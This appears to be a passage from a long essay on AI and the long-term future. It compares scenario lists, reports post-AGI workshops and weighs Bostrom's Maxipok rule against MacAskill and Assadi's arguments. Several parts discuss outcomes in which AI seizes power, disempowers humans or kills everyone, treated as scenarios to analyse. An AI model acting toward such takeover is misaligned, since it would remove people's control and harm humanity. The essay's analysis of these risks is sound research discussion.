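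An alert channel could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might also help governments agree on how large the danger is, which the decision in the two-country example depends on. But a lasting ban would need agreed limits, inspections and some response to violations, and the public record of these talks includes none of them. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, there is also very little time to negotiate them.

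### How the published lists compare

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight scenarios, based on a review of existing work and interviews with 26 people. The scenarios were chosen for their potential impact rather than their probability. They combine two kinds of development, by one leading actor or by several in a tight race, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because its development stops.

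Most entries in the three longest lists fit the seven candidates, though some only loosely:

| Candidate | Tegmark, as summarised by Conn | Pavel and colleagues | Herrington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no successor | Self-destruction | None | Major catastrophe, if nobody survives |
| Extinction, AI civilisation | Conquerors; Descendants | None | Everyone dies |
| Humans powerless | Zookeeper | The AGI Coup | AI tyranny; two worlds of extreme suffering |
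| Rule by a human group | Enslaved God | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage | AI aligned to its creators; two versions with society in control |
| Benevolent AI | Benevolent Dictator; Protector God | None | Takeover with good results |
| Balance of powers | Libertarian Utopia | Coalition of democracies; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier | Decentralised superintelligence |
| No superintelligence | 1984; Reversion; Gatekeeper; Egalitarian Utopia | The Corked Bottle; Mushroom Cloud Computing | No superintelligence |

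All three lists include human rule through AI, a division of power and a world that stops before superintelligence. This agreement is only modest evidence that those outcomes are likely, because the writers draw on largely the same discussions. Herrington describes himself as a voracious consumer of AI safety writing, and Pavel and colleagues warn that any blind spots among the experts they interviewed may have carried over into the scenarios.

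The lists differ mainly because their makers had different purposes. Pavel and colleagues wanted to inform American policymakers, so they judge outcomes by which states gain or lose power, and human extinction has no entry of its own. Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios have either no superintelligence or only one that prevents others, including the scenario where humanity destroys itself first. Innovation Vista, in notes on Tegmark's book, explains that people in his Egalitarian Utopia don't build superintelligence because they have no incentive to. That is a fragile basis for a permanent state, since one person with an unusual motive might be enough to end it.

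Several entries are events or passing stages rather than end-states. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is a war that halts AI development, but survivors could start again after rebuilding their factories. "The New '90s" recalls the decade when the United States temporarily had no serious rival. Pavel and colleagues use the term "end states" for the balance of power that follows AGI, whether or not it lasts for thousands of years.

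Herrington's list has the same limitation. A commenter pointed out that a major catastrophe is an event people might recover from, and that a world where misaligned AI chooses not to take over seems unstable. Herrington agreed about the catastrophe and said he meant conditions that would dominate the next few centuries or a millennium or so. He defines his category "everyone dies" as a population fall of more than 99.9% over the century after an AI takeover, which could leave nearly eight million people alive.

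Baum and colleagues use four much broader classes. Civilisation stays roughly as it is in a status quo trajectory, suffers serious harm in a catastrophe trajectory, takes a fundamentally different course in a technological transformation, and expands beyond Earth in an astronomical trajectory. They consider the status quo unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. A technological transformation is a turning point that could lead to any of the seven candidates. The astronomical class specifies a civilisation's size but not whether humans, a dictator's AI or a paperclip-maker runs it.

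The three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe are predictions about AI, and each corresponds to a different part of the list. Dominance leads to rule by a human group. The extinction doctrine covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the basic economic and political order. Even its boldest supporters expect humans to remain in the economy as owners and consumers. But if people did no work and lived entirely off what they owned, their security would depend on AI-run institutions continuing to respect their property. Unless something else protected them, replacement would be a stage on the way to one of the other end-states.

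### The post-AGI workshops

Researchers have held a series of workshops on whether any good state could be stable after AGI. At the July 2025 meeting, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, and Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence. Ngo recommended aiming for healthy unequal relationships, like those between parents and children. The comparison is appealing but imperfect, because parents evolved to love their children, and a child eventually grows up to be the parent's equal.

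The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped organise the workshop, as saying that nobody has yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He thought the best plan still amounted to asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights would hold. He doesn't claim that such a trajectory is impossible, and he argues for building a new research field to look for one.

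The next workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, covered more economics. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and Anders Sandberg on "Cyborg Leviathans and Human Niche Construction". One conclusion was that a proper basic income for the whole world would be extremely expensive. Paying eight billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, which is most of what the world now produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payment would take less than a tenth of output. But people would have to secure the payments while they still had the leverage to demand them, and they may lose that leverage before the economy has grown enough to fund the payments.

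Participants still had no good answer to how the world could be pleasant for humans after AGI, though they had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. Some thought alignment would be easy and wanted to solve the problems that would follow it. Others thought alignment would be hard and hoped that discussing those later problems would persuade people to halt AGI altogether.

A third workshop followed in Berkeley in May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced talks by Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and David Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work. The workshop's organisers were still asking whether any equilibrium could preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage.

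One reply to Duvenaud is that we only need to solve alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could then find the answers itself. Amadori and colleagues' account of the dominance doctrine shows a gap in this reply, because a superintelligence aligned with one state or company would find answers that suited its owners. Patell's two-state model is a more specific reply, since it describes a stable outcome in which competing states still look after their citizens. But it starts with two powers already in place and doesn't explain how the world would come to have exactly two.

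*Mapping Positive Visions* is the fullest reply. It covers peace through abundance and a guaranteed right to leave, as well as a bargain in which humans keep a limited part of the universe and AIs take the rest. In another group of proposals, AI works out what people would want if they had thought longer and knew more. In a further group, the goal is a temporary condition in which nobody makes irreversible choices and people keep thinking about where to go next.

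Many end-states have been proposed, and at least some of them would respect human interests if they lasted. But Duvenaud asked for a trajectory, and the survey concludes that these visions tend to "lack a theory of transition". Peace through abundance, for instance, requires that no single power gets a decisive lead before everyone is rich, yet a power would gain the most from taking such a lead in the last years before abundance. The bargain over the universe has a similar problem. Humans need something to offer or threaten in a negotiation, and they may have very little of either by the time AIs are strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

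## Does it matter which surviving future is entered?

A civilisation that began on Earth could survive under a benevolent AI, under a lasting dictatorship, or in a galaxy shared by rival powers. Someone who wants the long-run future to go well could try to make disaster less likely, or to make a good surviving future more likely than a mediocre one. Bostrom argued in 2013 for concentrating on preventing disaster. His rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

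Under the rule, some futures in which humanity survives still count as failures, because an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. A cruel and permanent dictatorship would be a failure, and so would a civilisation that did well for a time and then permanently ruined its prospects. But every future that avoids existential catastrophe counts the same, whether it is barely acceptable or the best possible.

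His argument depends on how many lives are at stake. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more human lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives on average, far more than almost any ordinary good deed.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead objected that this reasoning supports work on anything that affects humanity's long-term potential, not just existential risk. Making 10¹⁶ future lives 1% better is worth about as much as raising the chance that those lives exist by one percentage point. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord graphs humanity's value at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Extinction cuts the curve off, while a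 lasting flaw lowers it everywhere.

### When preventing extinction makes the future worse

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turn this objection into a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the same time or money goes to waste. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids one. A catastrophe counts as zero. The gain from the action is

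$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term, called the action's existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, called its trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In one example, small terrorist groups can use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the world government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a net effect of −0.04.

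Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because only the 0.01 reduction in extinction risk counts under that rule. If the government permanently reduced the value of the future by 5%, it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

A defender of Maxipok could deny that such cases arise by assuming that futures cluster tightly into two groups, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, and that nothing we do can produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, an action can't make a good future 5% worse, so the trajectory term is close to zero and nearly all the value of any action comes from its effect on the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom himself had written that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality.

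### Would good societies converge on the best one?

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation above some moral threshold will keep improving until it is close to ideal. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track" (quoted by MacAskill and Assadi). On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would eventually achieve perhaps 90%, while one below the threshold would drift towards zero. This claim is narrower than the convergence thesis, since it covers only civilisations that start out good enough, but it specifies where they end up.

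Dichotomy would also hold if cultural evolution pushed every surviving civilisation towards the same mediocre society. Trying to steer towards one surviving future rather than another would then achieve nothing, although survival would be worth much less.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who holds all the power. No competitor forces the dictator to change, so society depends on what this one person wants. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, as the orthogonality thesis would allow. Even if moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it, a dictator who likes things as they are could avoid acquiring it.

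The best answer to this comes from economics. Suppose people have what economists call quasilinear utility, so that their satisfaction is

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. As an invented example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and let g(y) be 0.001y. An extra unit spent on oneself then adds 1/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 1,000. Someone with less than 1,000 units spends everything on herself, but someone with a million gives 99.9% of it to moral causes. If she cared only a tenth as much about morality, she would still give 99%. Even a slightly moral dictator who owned a galaxy might therefore use almost all of it for good.

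However, the argument shows only that very rich people will spend most of their wealth on whatever they never tire of, which could be living as long as possible or collecting galaxies as others collect stamps. A wish to be the richest person alive stops mattering once it is achieved, but many people who share that wish can together absorb unlimited resources. Moral preferences can also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a believer building endless temples to a favoured god, much as the followers of religions A and B in Bostrom's 1997 story spin their inscriptions.

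One reader suggested that moral preferences might converge if people want to do whatever is right, rather than something specific. Such people would revise their views as they shared what they knew, and might end up agreeing. Someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows would still disagree, because no fact settles their dispute. This seems right, but convergence would then depend on which kind of person holds power, and that could easily differ from one future to another.

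### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

Dichotomy could also be true if a very good future is easy to reach. In one such future, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free of war, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Few of us would trade that for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Perhaps we would refuse because such a world is already close to the best possible, in which case nearly every future without a catastrophe would be too.

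We can write a view of this kind as

$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right)$$

where v is each individual's wellbeing and f is a function that levels off below a ceiling, such as the hyperbolic tangent. With that function, a total of 1 unit of wellbeing gives 76% of the maximum value and 3 units give 99.5%. If most surviving futures contain at least 3 units, they are all about equally good.

This works only if the ceiling is at a convenient height. If it is so high that most futures contain between 0.01 and 0.1 units, a future with twice the wellbeing is almost exactly twice as good, and Dichotomy fails. If it is so low that the world has already reached 3 units, humanity's survival would add almost nothing, so there is little reason to care about the far future.

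The sum also includes everyone who ever lives, anywhere. The value of helping someone today would therefore depend on how many happy aliens there are in other galaxies, which seems absurd. If there are a great many, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so someone who believes in the ceiling should act much like someone who doesn't.

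Suffering raises a more serious problem, because it is hard to believe that badness has a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future solar system that will be full of beings in agony unless somebody uses a new technology. The technology would end civilisation painlessly with probability p, and otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when p is above 90%. (The paper says "less than 0.1", apparently a slip for 1 − p.) If badness keeps growing in this way, bad futures can range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad, and making one less bad could be worth more than preventing extinction.

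A view that combines a low ceiling on value with no floor has an even stranger result, since it might favour extinction. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and one solar system's worth of happiness would already be near the ceiling. If there were more than about a 1 in 10²² chance that someone would fill all those systems with suffering, humanity's survival would be bad on average. One reader replied that a future with vast numbers of lives not worth living is very unlikely, but that isn't enough to avoid the result, because such a future would have to be far less likely than almost anything we can estimate.

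### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A defender of Dichotomy can accept that societies won't converge and that value has no ceiling, but argue that one way of using matter and energy produces far more value than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this ideal use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other would get close to nothing by comparison. In their precise version of the claim, ordinary positive uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best ones.

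They don't think this claim follows from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because future people won't necessarily choose worthless ones. Almost all arrangements also fail to produce a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on how widely experiences vary in intensity. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next most intense. Research on perception suggests a narrower range, because the felt strength of light, sound or weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Both could be true if intensity varies little within a domain but greatly between domains. For example, having twins may not bring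 twice the joy of having one baby, but either could bring far more joy than eating ice cream.

People's choices count somewhat against the claim. MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neutral. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. But people may be bad at imagining the best possible experience. Evolution made their pain stronger than their joy because an animal can lose far more in a minute than it can gain, and minds with a different origin might not have this limit on joy.

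MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim. That seems sensible, especially since the claim is even harder to test if beauty or satisfied preferences matter as well as pleasure.

### Dividing the stars

Even if valorium exists, Dichotomy fails when different groups control different parts of the universe. If groups that produce valorium hold 30% of the resources and the rest produce a thousandth as much value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Other splits give other intermediate values. If star systems are easy to defend, the split could last.

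A small change in how the future is split can matter more than an equally small change in the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the valorium producers will have a 30% share of the future if it is avoided. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 to their expected share. Raising their share by one percentage point adds 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, three times as much.

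One critic argued that division could support Dichotomy, because with a great many groups, good and bad choices would average out and all surviving futures would be worth about the same. If each of ten groups has an independent 50% chance of producing valorium, the share that produces it could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. With a million equal groups, it will almost always be between 49.9% and 50.1%. But real groups would not be independent if they had all inherited their values from a few states or companies on Earth. Even if their choices did average out, people today might still be able to change the 50% chance itself.

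MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be unsure whether value has a ceiling, whether societies converge and how good valorium is, so our estimates should include many futures of middling value. This argument does not hold if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true than when it is false, because the theories that support Dichotomy would then dominate the calculation even if they were unlikely.

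They reply that this way of weighing theories leads to absurd results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than typical ones, a 1% chance that they are 100,000 times better, and a 0.1% chance that they are 10 billion times better. Multiplying each chance by how many times better the best uses would be gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million. The most extreme theory gets the most weight despite being the least likely, and an even more extreme one would outweigh it. This is a good reason to distrust the method, though it doesn't give us a better one.

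### Who would come after humans?

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if most other mammals survived. Even if that never happened, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance that our part of the cosmos would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as our own descendants, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first appears, which matches his rough estimate.

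That proviso matters a great deal, because if a replacement civilisation were worth only half as much as ours, preventing extinction would be worth about 38% less instead of 75% less. Bostrom points out that a successor species might be intelligent without having the qualities we value, and that a successor is less likely to evolve if the great apes die too. The cause of extinction also matters, since heating the planet enough to kill everyone would probably kill most other mammals. We can't rely much on aliens either, because Sandberg and colleagues estimate an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe if nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. New civilisations could still arise elsewhere later.

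The replacement could also be the AI that killed everyone. Anyone who calls that a bad outcome for the very long run must believe that AI civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill observes that someone willing to make that judgement can't easily refuse to compare one human government with another.

### Do other effects fade away?

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy is false, as long as existential catastrophes are the only events with permanent effects. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) finds it hard to believe that we can predictably affect anything else over trillions of years. She notes that the effects of people's actions often disappear within years. She also suspects that some of the recent interest in dictatorship and concentrated power has social causes, such as political division in the United States and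 a wish to find common ground with people who doubt that extinction is likely.

MacAskill replied that there is less than a 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of the civilisation that Earth's life produces. He accepts that the second figure would be lower if it counted only changes whose effects we could predict. One commenter asked whether his 1% figure accounted for the risk of mirror life before AGI. The comparison also omits the size of the changes, which matters because a 1% chance of losing everything is the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing 2%.

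Another commenter, Ben Millwood, pointed out that preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the danger later becomes very low. If the risk stays at 10% per century for ever, civilisation will survive nine more full centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that only to ten. If the danger instead disappears after this century, removing this century's risk adds 10% of the entire future. Whatever made civilisation permanently safe, such as settling many star systems, might also make its values or institutions permanent.

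Hutchinson concedes that she may have focused too much on extinction, and that her intuitions may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. MacAskill and Assadi add that if all other effects did fade, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule is narrower than Maxipok, and it would give no reason to prevent an AI takeover that left a lasting AI civilisation.

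### How much room is there for improvement?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares reducing the risk of catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives, using rough numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the average future after doing so is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as eliminating the risk.

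These figures measure the size of each problem, not how easily anyone could solve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and because of it he is unsure whether improving surviving futures deserves higher priority than survival. The 10% figure also depends on the disputes about value above. If value has a low ceiling, an ordinary happy society might already score 90%, and far less would remain to gain.

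One published criticism is that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The critic suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Such arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that they are testing a more precise version of the rule, and their divided universe remains a counterexample to that version. But they do not show that the weaker claim is false, and if it is true, it could still guide many decisions.

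A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, complained that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk, since slowing AI down and racing to build a safe one can both seem right. It is at least as hard to know how to improve the values of a civilisation a million years from now.

Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on which values should last. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still choose among many futures. He and Assadi propose treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. States that disagree about the ideal society could accept both. But a treaty limiting bioweapons protects people only while it is in force, so giving it an expiry date to preserve future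 choices could raise the risk of extinction.
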